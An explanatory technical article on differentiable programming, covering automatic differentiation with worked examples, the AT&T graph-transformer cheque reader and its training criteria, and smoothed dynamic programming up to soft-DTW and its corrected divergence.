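# Differentiable programming: keeping engineered structure in jointly trained systems

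## What differentiable programming is and what it promises to keep

Differentiable programming is a way of writing programs so that software can compute the derivative of a program's output with respect to its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and use that derivative to train them. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024; last revised August 2026) includes programs with loops, branches and data structures in its definition. Neural networks are the best-known example, but a physics formula, a sorting routine or a renderer (a program that draws an image from a description of a scene) can be one too. Classical programs like these contain a lot of hard-won knowledge. Engineers hope to place them inside trained systems and keep, after training, the qualities that made them useful.

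### Between a pipeline and a single network

In a small example, a camera films the first instant of a throw, and a system must predict how far away the ball lands. Every throw is at 45 degrees.

Engineers can build the system as a pipeline. One engineer writes or trains a program that estimates the launch speed from the video, and checks its estimates against a radar gun. A colleague feeds the speed into the textbook formula R = v²/g, which gives the range on level ground without air resistance from the launch speed v and the gravitational acceleration g. Each part is a module with a defined input, output and job. If the prediction is wrong, somebody can compare the estimated speed with the radar reading to find out which module failed. The weakness is that the engineers never use the landing spot to improve the speed estimate. They tune each module on its own measure, and the errors of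 one pass into the next.

The opposite choice is to train one neural network to predict the distance directly from the video, using filmed throws with measured landing distances. The network learns what to look for in the picture and how to use it at the same time. Blondel and Roulet credit this kind of training with solving tasks, such as image recognition, that hardly anyone could program by hand. But no number inside the network has to represent the launch speed, and the network has to learn from examples that range grows with the square of speed, which physicists could have written down in advance.

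Differentiable programming offers a middle course between these. A network turns the video into a speed v, the fixed formula turns v into a range R, and the engineers train the whole system using only landing distances. The formula is an example of structure, which is anything an engineer fixes in a module before training, whether its steps, its equations or the meaning of its quantities. In joint training, several connected modules have parameters, and gradient descent adjusts them all to reduce one final measure of error.

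### How a program gets its derivative

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures the system's error. Here it is the squared difference between the predicted and the measured distance. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

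Suppose the network outputs v = 10 metres per second. With g = 9.8, the formula gives R = 10.20 metres, but the ball landed at 12 metres. To find how v should change, we split the calculation into elementary steps and apply the chain rule, which gives the derivative of the whole calculation as the product of the derivatives of its steps. In the table, the values run from top to bottom and the gradients from bottom to top.

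| Step | Value | Derivative of the loss with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| v, from the network | 10 | −0.3665 × 2 × 10 = −7.33 |
| a = v² | 100 | −3.592 ÷ 9.8 = −0.3665 |
| R = a/g | 10.20 | 2 × (−1.796) = −3.592 |
| L = (R − 12)² | 3.23 | 1 |

The derivative with respect to v is about −7.33. Because it is negative, raising v lowers the loss, so training raises v. A step of a tenth of the gradient would take v to 10.73 and R to 11.75, and the loss would fall from 3.23 to 0.06. In practice v is an output of the network, so the backward calculation continues through its layers. If the network's last operation multiplies a parameter w by an internal value of 2 to get v, the derivative with respect to w is −14.66, and the same rule applies to every earlier layer. The formula has no parameters and does not change, but during training it converts an error in metres on the ground into a correction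 in metres per second at the hand.

Software that carries out this bookkeeping performs automatic differentiation. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes it from three older methods. Deriving the formulas by hand is slow and error-prone. Numerical differentiation estimates the derivative by changing an input slightly and measuring the change in the output. In the example, moving v from 10 to 10.01 gives −7.29 instead of −7.33, and a smaller change eventually runs into rounding error. Worse, the method needs at least one extra run of the program for every parameter, and networks have millions. Symbolic differentiation manipulates expressions, which can become very long. Baydin and colleagues demonstrate this with a short rule that multiplies 4x by 1 − x and uses the result as the next x. The derivative of the fourth expression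 in that sequence already has four long products before simplification.

Automatic differentiation avoids the swelling because it keeps numbers rather than expressions. It also handles loops and branches, because whichever path a program takes, the computer executes a list of arithmetic operations, and applying the chain rule requires only that list.

The amount of computation depends on the order in which the derivatives are calculated. Forward mode calculates them as the program runs, for one input at a time, so a million parameters require a million runs. Reverse mode runs the program once, stores the intermediate values and then works backward from the output, as in the table. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to all inputs, which is enough for a loss because a loss is a single output. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks,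 is a special case of reverse mode.

Each forward step has one matching backward step. Blondel and Roulet estimate that if the two take about the same amount of computation, computing the gradient takes roughly twice as much as running the program. For programs made up only of additions and multiplications, Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that the smallest such program for the gradient is at most five times the size of the smallest program for the function. Neither ratio depends on the number of parameters, which is why it is feasible to train networks with billions of them.

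Reverse mode can use a lot of memory because the backward run needs the program's intermediate values. Storage grows with the length of the program, which is a serious problem for a simulator that takes thousands of time steps. Checkpointing reduces storage by keeping a few values and recomputing the others. With repeated halving, a chain of 1,024 steps needs about 10 stored values instead of 1,024, but 5,120 step evaluations instead of 1,023.

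Discrete steps are a harder limit than memory. Suppose the system rounds R to whole metres before comparing it with the measurement. At v = 10 the rounded range is 10, and it is still 10 after a small change in v, so the derivative is zero and training stops, even though the software has computed the derivative correctly. Comparisons, sorting and discrete choices all behave like this. The usual remedy is to replace the hard step with a smooth approximation, called a relaxation. A number called the temperature sets how closely the relaxation follows the original step, and at zero the two coincide. This is why Blondel and Roulet insist that applying automatic differentiation to existing code is not enough, and that people have to design programs with derivatives in mind.

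### Where the name came from, and a claim attached to it

The method is decades older than the phrase. bonotake (2019), a blogger who wrote to several of those involved, traced the idea to a 2015 post by Chris Olah. Olah compared neural networks with functional programming, in which programmers build programs by composing functions, and wrote of a "differentiable functional programming language". A year later, David Dalrymple dropped the word "functional" in his Edge essay *Differentiable Programming*. He imagined a programmer who sketches a program's structure and leaves the details to an optimizer.

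The phrase "differentiable programming" became popular in the first week of January 2018, during a dispute over the limits of deep learning. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) recounts that Marcus, a professor at New York University, had published a list of deep learning's failings, and that the researcher Thomas Dietterich replied that deep learning was essentially a new style of programming whose reusable parts the field was still working out. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich. In a Facebook post from the same days, *Differentiable Programming*, LeCun (2018) declared that the new term should replace "deep learning", while admitting that it was "little more than a rebranding" of current techniques. He cared about the kind of software people had begun to write, built from blocks that have parameters, with loops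 and conditions that change the network from one input to the next. He added that his group's framework had handled one such kind of network in 1994, the graph transformer networks later used to read bank cheques.

In February 2019, Mike Innes offered a bolder reading in *What Is Differentiable Programming?*, written for the team behind Flux, a machine-learning library for the Julia language. He presented the practice as a move away from deep learning's ever-larger models and towards simpler ones that use more of a problem's structure. He argued from the history of image recognition. A single plain network layer can in principle classify pictures of cats, but only as a sort of lookup table, perhaps with more parameters than there are atoms in the universe. Convolutional networks succeed because they slide the same small filter over the whole image, so they detect an edge the same way wherever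 it appears. Innes called this filter, which encodes a fact about images, the first and simplest differentiable program. He thought scientists do the same thing when they fit differential equations to data, using models that can represent far fewer functions and so reach a good fit more easily. He saw the next step as putting whole physics engines and renderers inside trained systems.

Innes supports this argument with examples but no measurements. Differentiable programming does not by itself favour small models. Blondel and Roulet treat transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, as differentiable programs like any other, and a backward run can train either a ballistics formula or a network with billions of parameters. Whether a system gets simpler depends on whether its engineers put structure in and whether that structure works well enough to justify using it instead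 of a bigger network, which has to be tested for each system.

Part of what Innes complained of has since improved. In 2019 he wrote that researchers had to rewrite a physics engine from scratch in a restricted modelling language before they could differentiate it. In *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, Tao, Tong and Tan (2026) describe frameworks such as PyTorch as able to pass gradients through ordinary control flow, iterative solvers and physical simulations. How training then changes the parts is a separate question, which easier differentiation does not answer.

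### What may or may not survive training

An engineer who puts a classical algorithm into a trained system wants to keep the algorithm's steps, the meaning of its parameters and intermediate values, and its guarantees about the output. The system can lose any one of these while keeping the others.

The steps look safest, because nobody trains the code of the range formula. The program squares v and divides by g however much the network changes. But engineers often deliberately loosen the steps. If they replace a hard step with a relaxation, they train a slightly different program from the one they started with. If they add a correction from a second network, R = v²/g + c, with no limit on the size of c, the formula still runs, but after training c may account for most of R. Other researchers drop the fixed code altogether and train a network to imitate an algorithm. The literature review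 in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that comparatively few studies of this kind have checked whether the network's internal computation follows the algorithm. It also cites Klindt (2023), where models trained to add real numbers fitted their training range without learning exact addition, and failed outside it.

The meaning of parameters and intermediate values is more fragile. Flux notes that mechanistic models are attractive partly because their parameters usually have a clear physical interpretation, so a person can read off what the model estimates about the world. A model is inspectable if these values represent the quantities they are named for and a person can check them. In the example, v is a speed, which a radar gun can check. However, the loss depends only on R. Suppose air resistance shortened the throw, and the ball that landed at 12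 metres really left the hand at 11.2 metres per second. The formula ignores air resistance, so training moves v to 10.84, where R is 12, and keeps it there. The predicted distances are then correct, but v is not the ball's actual speed.

The problem gets worse if the engineers let training adjust g as well. The derivative with respect to g is about +3.74, so gradient descent lowers g while it raises v. A speed of 10 with g at 8.33 fits the throw as well as a speed of 10.84 with g at 9.8, and so do countless other pairs. Neither parameter is identifiable here, meaning that the data don't single out one value for it. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, use the term "algorithmic alignment gap" for cases where a network keeps the layout of an algorithm but its trained parameters may no longer correspond to one.

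Guarantees are the third thing an engineer may want to keep, and they are often the reason for choosing a classical algorithm. A shortest-path routine returns a shortest path, and a good solver can prove that its answer is optimal or nearly so. For solvers with learned parts, Tao and colleagues consider the gap between the answer and the true optimum a central open question.

Some guarantees hold by construction, meaning that they hold for every value of the trained parameters. Flux gives the example of a drone whose flight planner is an ordinary, reliable program, with a network that can make only provably small adjustments to the plan. One could build this by squashing the network's output into the interval from −1 to 1 and multiplying by five degrees. The drone's heading would then stay within five degrees of the planned one, even if the network's weights were random.

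A parameter-dependent guarantee holds only while the trained parameters satisfy some condition. If a trained number s replaces the fixed five degrees, the heading is guaranteed to stay within five degrees only if s does not exceed five. Gradient descent will push s past five if larger corrections lower the loss, so the engineers have to either cap s after every update or check it after training.

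Even the fixed limit only keeps the drone within five degrees of the planned path. If a jointly trained vision network gives the planner a map with a wall two metres from its true place, that path can run into the wall.

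## Graph transformer networks for reading cheques

A group at AT&T developed a system that read the amounts on bank cheques. It used a neural network to recognise characters, with classical algorithms around it, and the group designed it so that gradient descent could adjust the parts together. NCR built the system into its cheque-reading machines, which American banks began using in June 1996, two decades before "differentiable programming" became a popular phrase.

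A cheque gives its amount in both numerals and words, and the AT&T program read only the numerals. On business cheques, which are mostly machine-printed, the numerals are easy to read but hard to find, because there is no standard layout and a date or cheque number can look like an amount. On personal cheques, the numerals are easy to find but hard to read. The program could reject a cheque and leave it to a human operator. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) report in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that banks considered an automatic reader worth having if it read half of all cheques correctly and less than 1% wrongly.

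### From an image to an amount

Finding the characters and reading them are hard to separate. If a 4 is badly written as two separate pieces of ink, its right-hand stroke looks like a 1. The AT&T modules therefore delay the decision and pass on many hypotheses as a graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows (arcs). Each arc carries data, such as an image or a character label, and a penalty, which is low if the data look plausible. A path from the start node to the end node is one complete hypothesis, and its penalty is the sum of the penalties on its arcs. In *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio call a module that takes in graphs and outputs graphs a graph transformer, which is unrelated to the transformers in today's language models.

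The program starts from a graph with a single arc, which holds the image of the whole cheque. The field locator uses ordinary image analysis to find rectangles that may contain the amount. It outputs one arc for each rectangle. Each arc holds the rectangle's image and a penalty that depends on the rectangle's position, size and proportions.

The segmenter cuts each rectangle into pieces of ink. One rule drops a line from the top of the image. When the line meets ink, it follows the contour downward, and if it gets stuck in a dip, it goes straight through, which separates touching zeros. The segmenter deliberately makes more cuts than necessary. It then creates an arc for every piece, and for every group of neighbouring pieces that could be one character, so that each path uses all the ink exactly once. The penalties it assigns depend on features such as the gaps between the pieces.

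Next, the recogniser, a convolutional network called LeNet-5, processes the image on every arc. It replaces each arc with 96 new ones, one for each of 95 printable characters and one for rubbish. Each new arc carries the old arc's penalty plus the network's penalty for that class.

The grammar module removes strings that are not well-formed amounts. It combines its input graph with a second graph, in which every path is a well-formed amount, as if moving a token through each from its start node. The tokens may move only together, along arcs with the same label, and each joint move creates an output arc whose penalty is the sum of the two arcs' penalties.

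Finally, the Viterbi algorithm finds the path with the lowest penalty. It works through the nodes in order and computes for each node n

v(n) = min over incoming arcs i of [c(i) + v(source of i)],

where c(i) is the arc's penalty and v is zero at the start. It notes which arc won at each node, traces the winners back from the end and reads off their labels.

For example, suppose a cheque is for 34, with invented penalties. The segmenter has cut the ink into the 3, the left part of the 4 and the 4's right-hand stroke. One path reads the 3 (penalty 0.2) and then the other two pieces together as a 4 (1.0), for a total of 1.2. Another path reads the 3 (0.2), the left part of the 4 as a whole 4 (0.5) and the stroke as a 1 (0.3), for a total of 1.0. The second total is lower, so the program reads 341. The grammar doesn't prevent this error, because 341 is also a valid amount.

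### Sending the gradient back through the search

The path search makes a discrete choice, which can make a derivative useless, as rounding the ball's range did in the earlier example. The derivative remains useful here because the loss depends on the penalty of the chosen path rather than on its labels. That penalty is the smallest sum of arc penalties along any path, and it changes smoothly as long as the same path has the smallest sum. Raising the penalty of an arc on that path by 0.01 raises the minimum by 0.01, so the derivative is 1. For every other arc it is 0. The derivative is undefined only at an exact tie. Backpropagation then carries each arc's derivative into the run of the recogniser that produced its penalty. All these runs use the same weights, so their contributions to the gradient add up.

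The minimum ignores every path but one. The forward algorithm uses the same recursion but replaces the minimum with a soft one, the simplest case of the smoothed recursions in the next section:

softmin(x₁, …, xₖ) = −log(e^(−x₁) + … + e^(−xₖ)).

For the two paths above, this gives −log(e^(−1.2) + e^(−1.0)) = 0.40. The derivative with respect to each path's penalty is that path's share of the sum, which is 0.45 for 34 and 0.55 for 341. An arc receives the sum of the shares of all the paths that run through it, so the 3, which is on both, gets 1. Every path gets some gradient, and paths with lower penalties get more.

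### Four training criteria

One reason the group trained on whole amounts was to avoid labelling badly cut pieces by hand. A recogniser that scores every candidate piece has to learn to reject bad cuts, and teaching it this separately would take thousands of labelled examples. LeCun and colleagues ask whether the right half of a cut-up 4 should be labelled as a 1 or as no character at all. With the graphs, a person only has to supply the correct amount. A filter then keeps the paths that spell that amount, whatever the cuts, and these paths form the constrained graph.

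LeCun and colleagues describe four losses that use it. Viterbi training minimises the penalty of the best correct path, here 1.2. Forward training minimises the soft minimum over all correct paths. If a different set of cuts also gave 34, with a penalty of 1.4, the two correct paths together would have a forward penalty of 0.60. This is lower than the penalty of 1.0 for 341, although each path's own penalty is higher. Counting agreement between segmentations as evidence makes sense.

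The discriminative versions subtract the same quantity for the full graph, which contains both correct and incorrect readings. Discriminative Viterbi training minimises the lowest penalty among correct readings minus the lowest penalty overall, here 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. Discriminative forward training uses soft minimums instead, giving 1.2 − 0.40 = 0.80. The difference equals −log(0.45), so minimising it maximises the correct answer's share, which one can treat as the probability of that answer.

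The table gives the derivatives for the two-path example. Gradient descent lowers the penalties that have positive derivatives and raises those that have negative ones. Forward training has the same column as Viterbi training here because only one path is correct.

| Arc | Penalty | Viterbi | Discriminative Viterbi | Discriminative forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece as 3 | 0.2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
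| Second and third pieces as 4 | 1.0 | +1 | +1 | +0.55 |
| Second piece as 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.55 |
| Third piece as 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | −0.55 |

### The collapse problem

The Viterbi column contains no negative numbers. Neither Viterbi nor forward training raises the penalty of a wrong reading, so the recogniser can reach a low loss by ignoring the image and giving every character a penalty near zero. The correct path then has a penalty near zero on every cheque, but so does every other path, and the program can't read. LeCun and colleagues call this the collapse problem.

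LeNet-5's last layer gives some protection against collapse, in which the network produces the same output for every image. Each character has a code of 84 numbers, all +1 or −1, which draw a stylised picture of it on a 7 by 12 grid. The penalty for a character is the squared distance between its code and the 84 numbers that the network computes from the image. If the codes are fixed and all different, no output can be at distance zero from all of them, so total collapse is impossible. A milder collapse can still happen, because a constant output is a flat spot in the loss that draws training in from almost every direction and is very hard to leave. If training can change the codes too, they can all merge into one, and the network can learn to produce that code for every image. The loss then improves while the codes, a readable part of the system, lose their meaning.

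Hidden Markov models, the probabilistic models that speech recognition relied on at the time, don't collapse, because their probabilities must sum to one, so raising some lowers others. The discriminative criteria get a similar effect from the subtracted term, which raises the penalties of competing readings. The discriminative Viterbi loss protects against collapse less well than the discriminative forward loss. If every penalty is zero, the Viterbi loss is 0 − 0 = 0, its lowest possible value. LeCun and colleagues say this criterion reduces the risk of collapse, and they note that its gradient vanishes once the correct path ties with the best one, so it creates no margin. The discriminative forward loss is high in a collapsed system. With two tied paths, one of them correct, it is log 2, or 0.69, and with a thousand it is 6.9. It approaches zero only when the wrong readings have much higher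 penalties than the right one. The AT&T group used it for the cheque reader and for a second system that read handwriting on pen computers. In the second system, they did let training change the codes.

### What joint training added

The cleanest measurements come from the handwriting system. The group first trained the recogniser on about 100,000 isolated characters, then trained the whole system on 3,500 lower-case words and tested it on 881 words by other writers. One version used a segmentation graph, while the other swept the recogniser across the whole word without cutting it.

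| System | Word error before and after joint training | Character error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation graph, no dictionary | 22.5% → 17% | 8.5% → 6.3% |
| Segmentation graph, 25,461-word dictionary | 4.6% → 3.2% | 2.0% → 1.4% |
| Swept recogniser, no dictionary | 38% → 26% | 12.4% → 8.2% |

Joint training removed between a quarter and a third of the errors in every case. The test was small, and with the dictionary the gain was about 12 words out of 881. Joint training also used 3,500 words that the other systems were not trained on, so some of the gain may be due to extra data. Hand-made structure helped at least as much as joint training. Restricting the output to the dictionary cut the word error rate after joint training from 17% to 3.2%. Before joint training, fitting guide lines to the whole word in preprocessing, instead of normalising each character separately, cut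 it from 7.3% to 4.6%.

The cheque reader is the better-known system but weaker evidence for joint training. On 646 business cheques automatically classed as machine-printed, it read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong, compared with 68%, 31% and 1% for the previous system. LeCun and colleagues credit the improvement to a larger recogniser with more training data, better use of the grammar, and the ease of testing and adjusting heuristics. They call the contribution of joint training minor, because they trained only a small subset of the parameters that way. On a natural mixture of business and personal cheques, they report 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong, which is right at the banks' threshold.

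Bottou, Bengio and LeCun (1997), in *Global Training of Document Processing Systems Using Graph Transformer Networks*, present a method that computes gradients for all the parameters in a system. In a later talk, *Energy-Based Models for Sequence Labeling*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (2005) still described the aim as making every module trainable. In the cheque reader, however, the gradients were practical only as far back as the segmenter.

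### What people could still read

Most of the structure stayed as people had designed it. The group wrote the rules for finding fields and cutting ink, drew the character codes and wrote the grammar. They also set the starting parameters of the field locator and the segmenter by hand. Gradient descent set the recogniser's weights, which make up the great majority of the parameters, and most of this training happened before the group put the modules together.

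An engineer could investigate why the program had misread a cheque by looking at the graph after each module. If the field graph had no arc for the correct rectangle, the locator was at fault. If no path through the segmentation graph cut the ink correctly, later modules could not fix the error. Otherwise, the correct path was present, and the engineer could compare its penalties with the winning path's, arc by arc.

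The cheque reader's output was always a well-formed amount, because the grammar module kept nothing else, and always the path with the lowest penalty, because the Viterbi search is exact. These guarantees held whatever the recogniser's weights were, but they did not ensure that the amount was correct. The handwriting system did not guarantee the lowest-penalty path, because its interpretation graphs were so large that the group used a search that drops unpromising paths early.

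The penalties also lost some of their meaning, because the group chose not to require each one to be the negative logarithm of a probability. Forcing the character probabilities to sum to one at every arc can discard the information that a piece of ink is not a character. The table shows the drawback of this choice, since the 3 has a derivative of zero under both discriminative criteria. Both paths include the 3, so its penalty could be 0.2 or 20 and the loss would be the same. The data don't determine that penalty, at least until there are competing readings of the same piece of ink.

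The program computes a probability only at the end, when it decides whether to reject a cheque. This probability is the share of its best answer among all readings. In the example, 341 has a share of 0.55, so any sensible threshold would send the cheque to a human.

### Automata in current libraries

Speech researchers were already using a close relative of these graphs, the weighted finite-state transducer, whose arcs carry an input label, an output label and a weight. They mostly used transducers to combine separately trained models. *Differentiable Weighted Finite-State Transducers* (Hannun, Pratap and colleagues, 2020) introduced a library that passes gradients through transducer operations, named GTN after the AT&T networks. The library is less general than the cheque reader, whose arcs could hold images. A transducer's arcs hold only labels and weights from a fixed set, which makes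 the operations easier to run efficiently.

The main loss is the discriminative forward criterion again, with scores in place of penalties. The programmer builds a constrained graph and a normalising graph out of small pieces, and the library computes the loss and its gradients. Hannun and colleagues show that two standard losses for speech recognition, which programmers usually write by hand, differ mainly in one small graph that adds an optional blank, a token that stands for no new character. On a handwriting dataset, adding scores for pairs of neighbouring letters cut the character error from 18.2% to 9.4% when there was no blank. With an optional blank, the error was 6.4% whether or not these scores were used. In another experiment, the graph contains every way to split a word into fragments, such as "the" into "th" and "e" or into three single letters. Training sums over the splits,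 just as the cheque reader summed over ways to cut the ink.

Speed limits what such libraries can do. With 1,000 word fragments, one pass through the training data took 17,939 seconds when the graph scored every possible pair, and 204 seconds after Hannun and colleagues had pruned the pairs. Newer work aims to speed up the backward run. Ondel Yang, Corro and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods*, describe these algorithms in terms of a semiring, which has two operations, one to combine the arcs along a path and one to combine alternative paths. Addition with a minimum gives the Viterbi algorithm, and addition with a soft minimum gives the forward algorithm. They note that k2, another library for automata, supports gradients only for the soft version, and that Hannun and colleagues also concentrate on that version.

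General automatic differentiation tools work with any smooth semiring, but they are slow. Ondel Yang and colleagues timed two of them on a basic building block, a long sum of products in the soft semiring. The backward run was several orders of magnitude slower than the forward run, although in theory the two need about the same number of operations. Combining the terms one by one creates a long chain of intermediate results, and the time goes into allocating memory for them.

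Rewriting the soft minimum as ordinary addition removes the need for intermediate sums. If z is the soft minimum of x₁ to xₖ, then e^(−z) is the sum of the terms e^(−xᵢ), and the derivative of z with respect to xᵢ is e^(z − xᵢ), which depends only on the final result and one term. For the path that read 34, the derivative is e^(0.40 − 1.2) = 0.45, the same share as before. The same step works for any semiring whose way of combining alternatives can be turned into ordinary addition, and Ondel Yang and colleagues extend it to the hard minimum. They report that their library, which they still call a prototype, computes gradients for whole automata orders of magnitude faster than existing tools.

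## Dynamic programming with a smoothed maximum

The Viterbi search in the cheque reader uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones in order and reusing their answers. The same method can label the words of a sentence, match a recording to its written music or line up two related proteins. The cheque reader's forward algorithm was a smooth version of one such search. Mensch and Blondel (2018), in *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention*, worked out how to smooth dynamic programs in general.

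### The best path and its derivative

Every dynamic program amounts to finding the highest-scoring path from a start node to an end node in a graph whose edges never lead back to an earlier node. The cheque reader looked for the lowest penalty, which is the same task with the signs reversed. The Viterbi recursion solves it, with a maximum in place of the minimum. We number the nodes from 1 to N in order, and write θ(i, j) for the score of the edge from node j to node i and v(i) for the best score of any path to node i, so v(N) is the best total score. Giving each of ten words one of three labels allows 59,049 possible paths, but the graph has only 87 edges, and the recursion visits each edge once.

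The search produces a score and a path, and their derivatives behave differently. Suppose there are two paths, with scores 3 and 2. The best score is 3, and its derivative with respect to an edge's score is 1 if the edge is on the winning path and 0 otherwise, as with the cheque reader's penalties. When the two path scores cross, this gradient jumps from one path to the other, which can disrupt gradient descent. The winning path is a list of ones and zeros marking which edges it uses. A small change in the scores doesn't change the list, so its derivative is zero, except at a tie, where it is undefined. The cheque reader avoided this problem because its loss used only penalties. But if the next module needs the path, as an alignment for example, no gradient gets back to the scores.

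### Smoothing the maximum

One way to write an ordinary maximum is as a weighted average. Choose weights q that are not negative and sum to one, so as to make the average of the scores as large as possible. The best choice puts all the weight on the highest score. Mensch and Blondel subtract a penalty Ω, called a regulariser, which depends on the weights:

max_Ω(x) = max over q of [q₁x₁ + … + qₖxₖ − Ω(q)].

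If Ω is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere), exactly one set of weights is best, and it changes continuously with the scores. These weights are the gradient of the smoothed maximum.

The usual regulariser is negative entropy multiplied by the temperature γ, or Ω(q) = γ(q₁ log q₁ + … + qₖ log qₖ). It is lowest when the weights are equal, so it pulls some weight away from the winner. The solution is

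max_Ω(x) = γ log(e^(x₁/γ) + … + e^(xₖ/γ)),

and each weight is the corresponding term's share of the sum. At temperature 1, with the signs reversed, this is the soft minimum from the cheque reader. For the paths with scores 3 and 2, it gives these values:

| Temperature | Smoothed maximum | Weight of the first path | Weight of the second path | Derivative of the first weight with respect to the first score |
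|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.444 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 3.313 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 3.000005 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the weighted average of the scores is 2.731 and the entropy adds 0.582, so the smoothed maximum is higher than either score. At temperature 0.1, the smoothed maximum is almost exactly 3, but the derivative in the last column is nearly zero. A low temperature keeps the program close to the original algorithm but leaves little gradient for training through the path. A very high temperature mixes the paths almost evenly, whatever their scores.

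Mensch and Blondel also study a second regulariser, γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which can give a path a weight of exactly zero. In the example at temperature 1, the second path gets zero weight and the smoothed maximum is 2.5, lower than the true maximum. They tested both regularisers on finding names of people, places and organisations in four languages. With the standard loss, the two sets of accuracy scores differed by at most 1.4 points out of 100. The squared regulariser gave fewer labels nonzero weight, which made it easier to see where the model was undecided.

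### The expected path

To smooth a whole dynamic program, one puts the smoothed maximum into the recursion at every node:

v(i) = max_Ω over incoming edges of [θ(i, j) + v(j)].

Each node then has a set of weights q(i, j), one for each incoming edge, which sum to one. A random walk starts at the end node and moves backwards, choosing each incoming edge with probability equal to its weight. Mensch and Blondel prove that the derivative of v(N) with respect to an edge's score is the probability that the walk crosses that edge. The gradient is therefore the expected path, the average of all the paths weighted by their probabilities. With entropy at temperature 1, these probabilities are the shares that the arcs received in the cheque reader's forward algorithm.

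One backward pass computes it. The pass starts with 1 at the end node, multiplies each node's value by q(i, j) to get the value of each incoming edge, and adds up the values that arrive at each earlier node. The work is proportional to the number of edges, as in the original algorithm.

A later module can take the expected path as its input in place of the hard one. By construction, the expected path is a mixture of valid paths whatever the scores, but it may not be a valid path itself. For example, if two alignments each have probability one half, the expected path is their average.

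The expected path is itself a derivative, so training through it requires differentiating a second time. Mensch and Blondel derived this second pass by hand. Training then takes only about twice as much computation, and on the word-labelling graph their code ran up to 50 times faster than PyTorch's general automatic differentiation.

They used it to align recordings of ten pieces of music with their scores. A simple classifier estimated which note each slice of sound contained, dynamic programming aligned the slices with the written notes, and they trained the classifier on the alignment error. On pieces left out of training, the average deviation from the correct alignment was 1.07, compared with 3.69 when they trained the classifier separately and 14.64 with random scores. The results varied a lot between pieces, and the deviation on the training pieces was only 0.17, so some of the gain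 did not carry over to new music. After training, they switched back to the hard algorithm so that the output was a single alignment rather than a mixture of several.

### How far the smoothed score can drift

Smoothing introduces an error at every node, and Mensch and Blondel bound the total. The true best score minus the smoothed one lies between (N − 1)L and (N − 1)U, where L and U are the lowest and highest values Ω can take for N weights. For entropy, L is −γ log N and U is 0, so the smoothed score is never below the true one and exceeds it by at most γ(N − 1) log N. As the temperature goes to zero, the error disappears, and the expected path becomes the best path if there is only one.

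Smoothing once over a list of all the paths is the natural definition of a smoothed search, but there are usually too many paths to list. Mensch and Blondel show that entropy gives the same answer whether one smooths over the whole list or at each step of the recursion. They also prove that entropy is the only regulariser with this property among those that add up the same function of each weight.

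An example with three paths, each with a score of 0, shows why. With entropy at temperature 1, combining all three at once gives log 3 and a weight of one third each. Combining the first two gives log 2, and then adding the third gives log 3 again, with the same weights. The squared regulariser also gives one third each when it combines all three at once, but if it combines the first two and then adds the third, the weights are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.62. The third path gets more weight only because it joins later. With entropy, the ratio between two paths' weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so a person can compare scores without knowing the shape of the graph.

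### Soft-DTW for time series

A year before this general treatment, Blondel helped to smooth one particular dynamic program, dynamic time warping (DTW). DTW compares two series that follow the same pattern at different speeds, such as slow and fast recordings of the same word. It lays the series along two sides of a grid. The cell in row i and column j has a cost, usually the squared difference between point i of one series and point j of the other. An alignment is a path from the top left corner to the bottom right that moves down, right or diagonally, and DTW is the lowest total cost of any such path.

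Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replaced the minimum in the recursion with a soft one:

r(i, j) = cost(i, j) + softmin of r(i−1, j−1), r(i−1, j) and r(i, j−1),

where the soft minimum is the entropy version above, with the signs reversed. Its gradient with respect to the costs is the average alignment, and the chain rule carries that on to the points of the series. An existing method for computing the average alignment took a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of grid cells. Running the recursion in reverse takes a number proportional to the cells themselves, but the program has to store the whole grid.

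Soft-DTW turned a measure of similarity into a training loss. In one experiment, two networks learned to predict the second part of a series, one trained with squared error and the other with soft-DTW, and the one trained with soft-DTW often predicted sharp changes better. Cuturi and Blondel also used soft-DTW to average sets of series, where it clearly outperformed earlier methods.

*Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (Blondel, Mensch and Vert, 2020) describes two flaws of soft-DTW as a loss. It can be negative, and with the squared cost, a series is never its own closest match at any temperature above zero. For example, when the series 0, 1 is compared with itself, the diagonal alignment has cost 0 and the other two have cost 1, so at temperature 1 soft-DTW is −log(1 + 2e^(−1)) = −0.55. When it is compared with the flatter series 0.2, 0.8, the cost of the diagonal alignment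 rises to 0.08, but the costs of the other two fall to 0.72, and soft-DTW falls to −0.64. So even if a network predicted 0 and 1 perfectly, gradient descent would push its output towards the flatter series.

The flaw arises because soft-DTW counts many alignments at once. Soft-DTW is lower than DTW by at most γ times the logarithm of the number of alignments, but that number grows very fast as the series get longer. Two series of 100 points have more than 10^74 alignments, so at temperature 1 the gap can reach about 172. Blondel and his co-authors point out that the flattening can help remove noise, but it means that soft-DTW is not a proper measure of difference.

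Their remedy is to subtract each series' comparison with itself:

D(X, Y) = softDTW(X, Y) − ½ softDTW(X, X) − ½ softDTW(Y, Y).

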